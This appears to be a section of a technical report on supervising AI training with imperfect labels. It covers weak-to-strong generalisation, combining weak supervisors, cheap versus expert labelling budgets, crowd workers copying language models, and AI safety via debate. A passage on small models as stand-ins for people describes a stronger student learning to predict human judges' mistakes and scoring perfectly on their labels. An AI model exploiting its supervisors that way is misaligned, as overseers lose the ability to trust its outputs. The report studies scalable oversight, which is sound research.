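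In a made-up example, four answers have true scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The student can only learn scores that change by the same amount from each answer to the next, and it picks the set of such scores closest to the labels.

| | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Supervisor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 3, 3, 5, 9 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 4, 4, 6, 10 |
| Scores the student learns | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3, 5, 7, 9 |
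| Supervisor's error | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Misfit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Student's error | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Supervisors 1 and 2 are equally inaccurate. Supervisor 1's errors vary up and down in a way the student can't reproduce, so they disappear from the student's scores. Supervisor 2 scores every item one point too high, which the student can reproduce exactly, so it learns the whole error. Supervisor 3 makes both kinds of error, and the student learns only to score too high.

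The proof treats each possible set of scores as a point in space and measures error as squared distance. The student's scores are the point closest to the labels among all the points the student can produce. If the student could also produce the true scores, the lines from its point to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the labels and the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student's point to each of them.

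This result requires the student to minimise squared error and to be able to represent the true function. The set of predictors it can reach must also be *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two predictors in the set is also in the set. The set is convex when training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but generally not when it adjusts the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, with an extra error term when the set isn't convex.

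Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit on simulated data and in predicting properties of molecules. They also suggest a rule for choosing among students trained by different supervisors: pick the student with the smallest difference between its supervisor's error and the misfit. For a property related to how well molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best of eight students, but choosing the student with the largest supervisor would have picked the same one. All eight students had errors above that difference, by 0.04 to 0.17, so the conditions of the theorem held only approximately.

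A large misfit can mean that the student has lost accuracy. When the researchers swapped the two models, so that the supervisor had the better representation of the data, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost. The same happened without a swap when there was little pretraining data, because the simpler network then learned the better representation. A developer can measure misfit without the true labels, but the measurement doesn't show whether the student has dropped the supervisor's mistakes or its correct answers.

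The theorem may help explain why a trained model picks up judges' shared preference for long answers but not one judge's lapses of attention. Length is much easier for a language model to represent than those lapses. Training may therefore remove some of the individual errors that voting removes but, like voting, keep the errors that judges share.

### Learning from several supervisors

If supervisors make different mistakes, those mistakes should be harder for the student to copy. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used five small language models from different developers to label proposed answers to science exam questions as right or wrong. The supervisors were 69–73% accurate, and the student, a model about seven times as large, had a ceiling of 89.8%. The table shows the student's accuracy with and without the loss that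 rewards confidence.

| Source of the labels | Ordinary loss | With confidence term | PGR with confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B alone | 80.7% | 84.1% | 71% |
| BLOOM-1B1 alone | 82.3% | 84.3% | 68% |
| TinyLlama alone | 83.2% | 83.8% | 64% |
| All five, weighted sum of the losses | 83.2% | 85.3% | 75% |
| All five, combined by FlyingSquid | 83.2% | 85.5% | 77% |
| All five, Bayesian method | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83% |

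FlyingSquid estimates the supervisors' accuracies from their votes alone, much as Dawid-Skene does, and gives the student one combined label. In the Bayesian method, the student learns from each supervisor's label separately. For each possible answer *k*, the student outputs a number α_k instead of a probability. The probability of that answer is α_k/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the numbers, and a larger α₀ means more certainty about that probability. The main part of the loss is −ln(α_k/α₀) for the labelled answer, as in ordinary training. The method adds a penalty for certainty about answers that contradict the label.

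With the ordinary loss, five supervisors were no better than TinyLlama alone. With the confidence term, the Bayesian method beat the best single supervisor by 2.3 points and FlyingSquid by 1.1. Cui and colleagues saw an advantage in all three training runs, but every run used the same 1,000 test questions, which gives an accuracy near 87% a standard error of about one point. The PGR of 83% also compares the student with individual supervisors, so it includes any gain from combining the five. Comparing the student's accuracy with that of the combined labels would separate this gain from the student's own improvement.

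Cui and colleagues call the supervisors complementary because they agreed with each other only about 75% of the time. But any two of the five would agree 59% of the time on yes-or-no questions if their errors were independent, given their average accuracy of 71%. Agreement of 75% implies a correlation of about 0.39 between their errors, which makes the five equivalent to about two independent supervisors. This may be why adding supervisors helped so little.

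In the second test, models had to pick out details, such as a restaurant's name, from commands to a home assistant. One approach took candidate answers from all the supervisors and kept the one they jointly rated most likely. With the ordinary loss, the student's score fell from 70.3 to 67.1 when the number of supervisors rose from three to five, below the best supervisor's own score of 68.0. Cui and colleagues suspect that TinyLlama's poor answers caused the drop. Students that learned from every supervisor's answer separately didn't show this drop, and the Bayesian method scored 72.1 with five supervisors and the confidence term. So reducing several judgements to one label before training can hurt the student's performance, at least for open-ended answers.

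Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, build a panel whose members correct each other. Each new supervisor concentrates on the parts of easy, correctly labelled answers that earlier supervisors got wrong. The panel then labels hard questions for the student. Each supervisor's vote has the weight

ln((1 − ε) / ε) − ln((1 − ε₀) / ε₀)

where ε is its error rate on the reweighted data and ε₀ is the error rate of the same model before fine-tuning. This is the log-odds weight from the rule for combining independent judges, measured from a different starting point, so a supervisor counts only if fine-tuning improved it.

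Agrawal and colleagues report that the method improved the panel by up to 6% and the student by up to 2.28% on hard questions from a different dataset. On data like the training data, the largest gains were 4% for the panel and 3.2% for the student. These figures are best cases and may come from different runs, but they suggest that a student gains less than its supervisors.

### Choosing which labels to learn from

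A developer can discard the labels that are probably wrong instead of improving them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network that uses a weak supervisor's internal activity as it finishes an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. The network learns from questions with known answers and then scores answers to questions from other datasets. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

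The table shows students' average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The supervisor was 43.1% accurate for the OLMo2 students and 52.6% for the Qwen3 students. All the methods used labels from the same weak supervisor but differed in which labels they kept.

| Student | Before fine-tuning | Random weak labels | Supervisor's most confident labels | Labels on which two supervisors agree | Trust function | Ground truth |
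|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 70.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

The student trained on the labels that the trust function kept, about 98% of which were correct. Of the eight students in the experiment, five had results statistically indistinguishable from training on ground truth, and one had better results. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report similar success on chess puzzles.

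They measure progress from the student's accuracy before fine-tuning, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's accuracy. This makes a big difference when the student is already much more accurate than its supervisor. For OLMo2-13B, random weak labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement by their measure, but the PGR would be 83%, and it would be 81% even without any fine-tuning. A high PGR for a modern student can therefore mostly reflect what the model could do before it saw any weak labels.

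Selection mattered less in mathematics. With a supervisor that solved only about 4% of the competition problems used for testing, randomly selected weak labels raised Qwen3-4B from 10.9% to 19.6%. Weak labels selected by the trust function raised it to 22.0%, and ground-truth labels raised it to 22.9%. With the other students and supervisors, the trust function beat random selection by only 0.6 to 0.7 points.

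The method needs correctly labelled questions in the same format, and it worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also can't be applied directly to human judges, because a developer can't read their internal activity. Developers can measure agreement and stated confidence in people, but these were less reliable guides in these experiments. For three of the eight students, keeping only labels on which two supervisors agreed gave worse results than choosing labels at random.

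In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to score each step of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. A large language model judged every step under three prompts. Several smaller models also tried to complete the reasoning from each step, and the step was rated higher if they often reached the right answer. The researchers combined these judgements into one label per step by majority vote. They then recorded whether the sources agreed on that step and on the 20 steps most similar to it.

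Chan and colleagues picked examples so that all four combinations of high and low agreement were about equally common, because keeping only the steps with the most agreement would leave mainly easy ones. They tested the reward model by having it choose the best of eight attempts for a type of cell that it had not trained on. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and balance missed effects against false alarms.

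| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among the attempts, no reward model | 55.6 |
| Reward model, one source of labels, all 351,000 examples | 62.0 |
| Reward model, several sources, all 351,000 examples | 64.0 |
| Reward model, several sources, 100,000 selected examples | about 64.5 |

Combining label sources raised the score by two points, and selecting less than a third of the examples gave about the same result. When a different model wrote the attempts, the full set scored 70.6, compared with 68.4 and 69.7 for two versions of the selection. The experiment is a useful test of noisy labels, but it tests weak supervisors poorly because the label sources had access to the correct final answers and the judging model was eight times as large as the student.

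### Why the most accurate panel may not train the best student

The rules in earlier sections for combining judgements are meant to make the labels as accurate as possible. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that this can be the wrong goal if the labels are for training. A model trained on the labels reproduces some of their errors but not others, so the goal should be to minimise the error that remains after training.

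The four answers with true scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 illustrate the difference. Suppose one supervisor scores them 5, 1, 3 and 11, and another scores them 3, 5, 7 and 9. Their mean squared errors are 9 and 1. The most accurate weighted average gives the first supervisor a weight of 10% and the second 90%, and has an error of 0.9. A student trained on that average has an error of 0.81. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels alone has an error of zero because it filters out every mistake, even though those labels have ten times the error of the average.

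In general, Li and Cai divide the error of a weighted panel into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. For a student that learns the closest predictor within its reach,

student's error = A + (the part of the panel's error that the student can represent)

where A is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. They give an example with two worlds in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, and their errors have the same overall spread. The student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the largest errors point in a direction that the student can represent. Li and Cai also prove that choosing weights for accuracy can leave the student with any multiple of the smallest avoidable error, although the absolute loss stayed bounded in their construction.

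No amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which weights are best. In another of their examples, each item has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. Supervisor 1 labels each item 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and Supervisor 2 labels it −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The true label is either ½*u* + *v* or its negative, −½*u* − *v*. The table gives the resulting average squared errors.

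| | Truth is ½*u* + *v* | Truth is −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on Supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on Supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights for training the student | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

A developer who doesn't know the truth would see the same items, labels and students in both columns. But Supervisor 1's student is worse than Supervisor 1 in the first column and better in the second, and the best weights are reversed. Giving both supervisors equal weight is safe here, since it raises the student's error only from 2 to 2.25. But the developer couldn't tell from any amount of unlabelled data whether training on Supervisor 1's labels helps.

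As in voting, an error shared by all the supervisors can't be detected from their disagreements, and here it can also change which weights are best. But with five supervisors, the best weights depend on at most four quantities that can't be worked out from the disagreements, and a developer can estimate these from some expert labels.

These results assume a *linear learner*. This means that training a student on a weighted mix of two supervisors' labels gives the same predictions as training one student on each supervisor's labels and mixing their predictions with the same weights. The assumption holds when training fits only the last layer under squared error, with settings that don't depend on the labels. It doesn't hold when developers fine-tune a whole language model, as in most of the experiments above. Li and Cai's proofs therefore show that accurate labels can be the wrong ones for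 training a student, but not how much this matters in practice.

### Small models as stand-ins for people

Most of these experiments use small models as the weak supervisors, and people may be harder to learn from safely. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Pretraining on human writing gives a model detailed knowledge of common misconceptions, but no similar practice at predicting the mistakes of a particular small model. In terms of the misfit theorem, the student is more likely to be able to fit human errors. It could learn to predict the judges' answers, mistakes included, and score perfectly on their labels. Larger students copy fewer of a small model's mistakes, but they might copy more when the supervisors are people.

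Pretraining may also have made the tasks too easy. The language tasks resemble questions that people have already answered online, so a student that reaches the right answer despite weak labels may be drawing on those answers. No such answers would exist for a question that nobody can answer. Burns and colleagues found that on many of the tasks, giving the largest models five worked examples was about as effective as fine-tuning them, so the necessary knowledge was easy to elicit.

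They tried to remove this advantage in an experiment with images. They took models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, and trained them on labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students still did considerably better than AlexNet. This shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having come across labelled answers in pretraining, but recognising everyday objects is very different from judging a proof or a research proposal.

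People also have some advantages over the small models in these tests. They can look things up, say when they are unsure, or hear arguments from both sides before they answer. Their mistakes may overlap less than those of five models trained on similar text, although evidence from human crowds suggests that people's mistakes overlap too. Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy by having schoolchildren aged about eight label data for the strongest available models. The closest test for the judges in this report would have adults label graduate-level science questions outside their field, with the answer key hidden until the student model has finished training.

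## Dividing a budget between cheap and expert labels

Most of the weak-to-strong experiments trained students on weak labels alone, but a developer can usually afford some expert labels too. Suppose an expert label costs $1 and a non-expert label costs $0.10, close to the $0.09 per rating in Allen and colleagues' study of news articles. If experts are always right, and non-experts are right 70% of the time with independent errors, $900 buys any one of these sets of labels:

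| Purchase | Items | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert per item | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Majority vote of nine non-experts per item | 1,000 | about 900 | about 100 |
| One non-expert per item | 9,000 | about 6,300 | about 2,700 |

### More votes or more items

For training, whether to buy several votes on one question or one vote on each of several questions depends on how the model treats similar questions. Suppose the budget covers nine votes and nine questions test the same point. A model that learns one rule for all nine questions averages the votes even if each question gets only one, and it sees eight more questions than if all nine votes went to the same one. A model that fits each label separately averages nothing, so each wrong label can cause a wrong prediction.

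Experiments have given mixed results on whether to repeat labels or label new items. Dorner and Hardt (2024) review several in *Don't Label Twice*. Sheng and colleagues (2008) found that repeated labels were better for certain decision trees when the labels were very noisy. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) found the opposite for fine-tuning language models with realistic amounts of noise. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled noise to the labels of handwritten digits. The noisier the labels, the more it helped to relabel old images instead of labelling new ones. One strategy they propose is to start with few labels per item and buy more repeats as training goes on.

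A developer who buys repeated labels can train on each one separately instead of combining them first. According to Dorner and Hardt, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that this worked better when judges often disagreed. Cui and colleagues saw something similar with several weak supervisors.

### Comparing two models

Dorner and Hardt prove that, on yes-or-no tasks and with a large enough budget, labelling more items once each is more likely to identify the better of two models than taking majority votes on fewer items.

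To see why, give each test item a score of +1 if only the better model matches the label, −1 if only the worse model does, and 0 if they give the same answer. The better model wins the comparison if the total is above zero. When errors are independent, the average score is

(2q − 1) · ε

where *q* is the accuracy of the labels and ε is the true difference in accuracy between the models. With single votes, *q* is 0.7 and 2q − 1 is 0.4. With nine votes per item, *q* is 0.9 and 2q − 1 is 0.8, so the average score doubles. But nine times as many items would cut the random error in the average to a third, which helps more than doubling the score.

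The table shows the approximate chance of identifying the better model on a $90 budget, assuming one model is 80% accurate, the other is 75% accurate, and their errors are independent. A tie counts as a failure.

| Labels bought | Non-experts right 70% of the time | Non-experts right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One non-expert on each of 900 items | 84% | 68% |
| Nine non-experts on each of 100 items | 72% | 62% |
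| One expert on each of 90 items | 76% | 76% |

Buying nine votes per item is never the best option here. At these prices, one non-expert label per item beats expert labels if the non-experts are right more than about 66% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover expert labels, but the same reasoning applies to them.

The calculation with averages only makes the result plausible. The proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the rate at which the chance of an unlikely total shrinks as the number of items grows. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for small budgets too. They checked almost five billion combinations of accuracies and sample sizes and found no exceptions other than those they attribute to rounding errors.

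They list three situations in which repeated labels may be worth buying:

- The developer wants to know a model's exact accuracy. Judged by single labels that are 70% correct, a model with 80% accuracy would appear to have 62%.
- Finding new items to label is expensive.
- The labels favour the worse model, for example because it trained on part of the test set.

The proof also assumes that a randomly chosen judge is more likely to be right than wrong on every item, which is false for questions that most people get wrong. If the worse model learned from the same kind of judges, it may repeat their mistakes and score higher than the better model because of them. Dorner and Hardt intend their result for cases where the majority opinion of the whole pool of workers counts as the right answer, but that opinion may be wrong on tasks that need experts.

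### Training on weak labels first and good labels second

Mallen and Belrose tested how to divide a training budget, using a small language model in place of non-expert judges:

1. Fine-tune Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 8,000 correctly labelled examples, and use it to produce weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a model 16 times as large, Llama-3 8B, on some of the weak labels.
3. Continue training the larger model on correct labels for other items.
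4. Test it on new questions, and repeat with different numbers of weak and correct labels.

The researchers set the price of a correct label at $1 and tried prices of $0.50, $0.10 and $0.01 for a weak one. Only the relative prices matter, since the researchers have in mind tasks where a correct label would cost far more than $1. The table shows the best result at a weak-label price of $0.10, averaged over three sets of common-sense and reading questions. The last two columns are calculated from the prices, assuming the developer spends the whole budget.

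| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Weak labels as a share of spending | Approximate purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 650 weak |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% | 1,220 weak, 135 correct |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% | 420 weak, 980 correct |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% | 4,097 correct |

Mallen and Belrose's table gives the share of labels, but their main graph plots the share of spending. In the table, 30% of the labels are weak at a budget of $1,025. The graph, which averages five tasks, shows that a developer with about that much money should buy no weak labels. The two results are nearly the same, because the weak labels in the table account for only 4% of the spending.

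Mallen and Belrose distinguish three budget ranges. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels, because 64 correct labels were too few to teach the model the task. With $1,024 or more, it was best to buy only correct labels. Between those amounts, a mixture worked best. The first weak labels improved the model quickly, but once it had learned what it could from them, further money was better spent on correct ones.

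Accuracy appears to change fairly little near the best share of weak labels. At $1,025, the basic method reached 82% with 30% weak labels, and two variants of it reached 82% with 90% weak labels. A developer who guesses the share slightly wrong may therefore lose little accuracy. The reported accuracies are probably a little high, because the researchers picked the best share for each budget after seeing the results.

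The price of weak labels mattered mainly at small budgets. Cutting it from ten cents to one cent per label raised accuracy from 70% to 74% with a $65 budget, but made no difference with $257 or more. At 50 cents per label, accuracy with a $257 budget was only 63%. Adding two worked examples to every prompt also helped at small budgets, raising accuracy with $65 from 70% to 75%.

The budgets leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak supervisor, which would cost $8,000 at these prices. Human judges wouldn't need that training, but without it they might be less accurate on a hard task. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the best mixture changes with the budget than of the budgets at which a developer with human judges should switch from one regime to the next.

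### Why larger models need fewer labels

Mallen and Belrose repeated the test with MMLU exam questions and three student models, using weak labels that were 70.2% correct. Between 256 and 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's existing knowledge, but they elicited most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. The researchers found no budget small enough to make weak labels worth buying for this model.

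A larger model probably knows most of the answers already, so a few correct examples are enough, and thousands of weak ones add mistakes but little knowledge. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to answer questions, and its fine-tuning service may include improvements of its own.

Leading models today are much more capable than these three, which would favour buying a few good labels if the models already have the knowledge the task requires. They are less certain to have it for the tasks in this report. If a model can't recognise a subtle security hole, ten examples probably won't teach it to. Mallen and Belrose also note that they tested only yes-or-no tasks and did not measure what it takes to exceed 99% accuracy, where expert labels for unusual cases might matter more.

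### Sending selected items to experts

Expert labels are worth more on items that the cheap labels get wrong. *Routing* means collecting cheap labels for everything and sending only selected items to a more reliable judge. Mallen and Belrose tried a simple version: they trained the larger model on weak labels, then had it pick the items it was least sure about to be labelled correctly. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% on a budget of $257 but made no difference on budgets of $1,025 or more.

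Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used routing for pairwise comparisons, with a language model as the cheap judge and people as the reliable one:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these choices and then scores all the answers.
3. The researchers rank the pairs by how far the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice above the other answer. A large positive gap suggests that the choice was right. A small or negative gap suggests that the pair is hard or the choice was wrong.
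4. If the gap is strongly negative, the program reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the safest of GPT-4o's labels, and the process repeats.

In tests on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, the reward model's agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labelled 7%. On HH-RLHF, each human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair, and on TL;DR 5.3 times as much.

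Xu and colleagues then used the final reward models to label all the pairs and trained language models on them. The table shows how often an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before preference training.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
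| GPT-4o, with people labelling selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People, all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Routing did better than human labels on every pair. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because the selection also removed noisy labels. But the differences on TL;DR are small, and the AI judge may be biased.

The gain in accuracy came from more than routing. The researchers also included each human label four times in the training data and left out many of the GPT-4o labels that looked doubtful. With neither step, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A small number of expert labels can easily have little effect when mixed into a much larger set of cheap ones.

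At the prices used earlier, labelling 10,000 items once with non-experts would cost $1,000, and expert labels for 6% of them would add $600, compared with $10,000 for expert labels on every item. But 6% may not be enough with non-expert judges, because GPT-4o was already right on about three-quarters of the pairs, and the people in this experiment were stating preferences rather than settling technical questions.

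Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, train a program to predict how well a reward model will perform depending on which pairs people label and which a language model labels. They then choose the division with the highest predicted performance. On 10,000 pairs that had both kinds of label, the chosen mixture produced a better reward model than either kind alone. In simulations, the method also worked on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with, for example, moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity.

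Experts can also explain their decisions, so that one judgement improves many labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six language models use an early draft of the experts' instructions to label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts then labelled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed most and gave their reasons, and a language model used these labels and reasons to rewrite the instructions. Models following the new instructions agreed with expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for models following instructions that experts had revised over six months. The new method took only a few hours of extra expert time.

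### What extra votes can't correct

Selecting items by disagreement misses the mistakes on which all the judges agree, and extra votes don't help with these either. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading.

| Votes per item | Cost per item | Majority right on ordinary items | Majority right on misleading items | Majority right overall |
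|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 9 | $0.90 | 98% | 10% | 80% |
| 101 | $10.10 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 80% |

Each judge is still right 70% of the time on average, but nine votes give 80% accuracy instead of the 90% they would give if the judges' errors were independent. The next 92 votes cost $9.20 per item and don't improve accuracy.

For $100, the developer could instead have an expert check 100 randomly chosen items. If each item already has nine votes, the expert will find about 20 wrong majority labels, give or take four, compared with about ten if the judges' errors were independent. The check therefore estimates the error rate and gives evidence that judges share mistakes. It corrects only the items the expert saw, but if most of the mistakes concern one topic, the developer can buy expert labels for the rest of that topic.

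The sample that experts check has to include items on which the non-experts agree. Suppose non-experts agree on 800 of 1,000 items and are wrong on 80 of them. Paying experts to settle the other 200 would correct none of those 80 mistakes. If experts also checked 50 items chosen at random from the 800, they would find about five mistakes, which suggests an error rate of 10%, or about 80 mistakes among the 800. That rate applies only to the agreed items, because experts checked every disputed item but only one in 16 of the others.

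*Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* covers a more complicated case, in which each decision to buy another label depends on the labels collected so far. It proposes a rule for buying cheap and expert labels within a fixed budget, and a way to estimate a model's performance from the results. Under mild conditions, the estimate approaches the true value as more data is collected.

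Expert mistakes distort the measurement too. If experts gave the wrong answer 10% of the time on these yes-or-no questions, independently of the crowd, they would disagree with 26% of the majority labels instead of 20%. If experts shared some of the crowd's mistakes, the measured error would be too low. Asking a second expert helps less when experts tend to make the same mistakes. Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, account for this correlation when they estimate whether another expert opinion is worth buying.

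### Correcting an evaluation with a few expert labels

A developer who wants to know how often a model is right can use expert labels to correct the non-experts' average without correcting every label. In a made-up example, non-experts accept 80% of a model's 2,000 answers. Experts check a random 100 of these answers and accept 70, while the non-experts accepted 82 of the same 100. The non-experts' acceptance rate is therefore about 12 points too high, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 68%.

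| Labels | Cost | Expected bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 non-expert | $200 | about 12 points too high | 0.9 points |
| 100 expert | $100 | none | 4.6 points |
| 2,000 non-expert and 100 expert | $300 | none | 3.9 points |
| 300 expert | $300 | none | 2.6 points |

The standard error of 3.9 points assumes that experts and non-experts disagreed on 16 of the 100 answers. The correction removes the bias, but a developer who hasn't yet bought any labels would do better to spend the whole $300 on experts. The combination becomes competitive if the crowd's mistakes are more predictable. If the two groups had disagreed on only six answers, always because the crowd was too generous, the standard error would be 2.5 points. The combination also makes sense if the crowd labels already exist or cost much less. At one cent per crowd label, it would cost $120. Spending that on experts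 alone would buy 120 labels and give a standard error of 4.2 points.

*Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) proposes a more sophisticated method called Maven. Maven is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates quantities at several levels together, such as the habits of individual voters and of voters in general. It also uses the order of the scores that the tested model gave the items, but not their values, because a model that gives one item 0.99 and another 0.6 may be overconfident about both and still be right about which is more likely to be positive.

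In tests on simulated and real data, Maven's estimates were less biased than those from crowd labels alone and varied less than those from expert labels alone. Meta uses it to evaluate models in its products. It works on yes-or-no tasks and, like the simple subtraction, depends on expert labels that represent the whole set of items.

Expert labels can also improve the individual crowd labels by helping the developer set the number of votes needed. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels (2012)* describes tuning the threshold of a majority vote this way. If experts find that non-experts accept too many answers, the developer can require seven votes out of ten instead of six. This corrects a general tendency to be too generous, but not a false answer that nearly everyone accepts.

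### Whether people are still the cheap option

Language models now compete with online workers as the source of cheap labels. *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation* (Liu and Hou, 2026) compared the two on 12,277 sentence segments from research articles in five fields. Small open models labelled these more accurately than workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and came close to GPT-4 at a much lower cost. Combining several small models did better than using one.

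Combining the models' labels with those of the human crowd worked better still, probably because people and models make partly different mistakes. If so, a human label can be worth buying even when it costs more and is less accurate than a model's. That advantage disappears if the human labellers ask a model for the answer.

Many online workers seem to use language models, at least for written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Of these, 44 had seen responses that appeared to come from a language model. The true share may be higher, because some researchers may have missed such responses or not looked for them. The paper also cites two earlier studies of the workers themselves. One estimated that 30–40% used language models to produce text.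 In the other, 34% of participants on the website Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions.

To estimate roughly how this could affect a panel, suppose that nine judges working alone would each be right 70% of the time, with independent errors, but that some of them copy the same language model's answer.

| Judges who copy the model | Panel accuracy if the model is 70% accurate | Panel accuracy if the model is 90% accurate |
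|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Three | 82% | 93% |
| Five | 70% | 90% |

Copying from an accurate model doesn't make the panel less accurate. But once five judges copy the model, its answer determines every vote, and the developer pays $0.90 for a label the model could have supplied for much less. Copying does more harm when workers are judging the outputs of the model they consult, or of a similar one. They may then copy the model's approval of its own mistakes, and the developer will record this as human approval.

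Among the 44 researchers who had noticed copying, the most common signs were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast answers (64% each), and 32% had noticed very similar answers from several workers. Most had expected the problem and taken precautions, such as warnings or attention checks. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably distinguish human answers from AI-assisted ones. Blocking copy and paste or showing the question as an image can reduce copying but does not stop it.

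The survey covers written answers, while most of the judgements in this report are votes. Voting takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so workers may have less reason to ask a model, unless the question is hard and technical. Votes also have no writing style to check for signs of model use. Developers could instead include questions with known answers that popular models get wrong in a characteristic way, and check whether workers make the same mistake more often than people without access to a model.

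## Helping non-expert judges with debate

Extra votes don't correct a mistake that most judges make, and experts can check only a few items. A developer can also try to make the judges more accurate before they vote by having AI systems explain the item to them. However, a judge who can't check an answer may not be able to check the explanation either. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, so each can point out the other's mistakes. Researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for one answer.

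### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). A typical version has five steps:

1. The experimenters choose a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each of two copies of a model.
2. Each copy writes an argument for its answer.
3. Over a fixed number of rounds, each copy reads the other's arguments, points out flaws in them and defends its own.
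4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks an answer.
5. If the debate is part of training, the winning copy earns a reward at the other's expense.

The case for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater offers a 50-step proof of something false. At least one step must be wrong, and the other debater only has to point to it, so the judge checks one step instead of 50. If the first debater defends that step with another argument, the new argument must also contain a mistake. The debaters can continue until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.

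Board games show how much work debate can save a judge. To confirm that a move wins, a judge working alone might have to consider every possible continuation. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 590 trillion sequences of ten moves. Two debaters who play the game out produce only one sequence, and the judge just has to see who won. In Irving and colleagues' analysis, which uses complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time can settle questions in NP by checking a single written proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger.

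Real debaters make mistakes, and a judge may not recognise a mistake even when someone points it out. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) includes a debate about whether electromagnets lift scrap iron. One debater claims that electromagnets are too weak to lift large masses. The other replies that this is wrong because electromagnets do lift magnetic materials. The paper presents this as a successful refutation, but a judge who had never heard of scrapyard magnets would see only two conflicting assertions.

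### Early experiments with a hidden text

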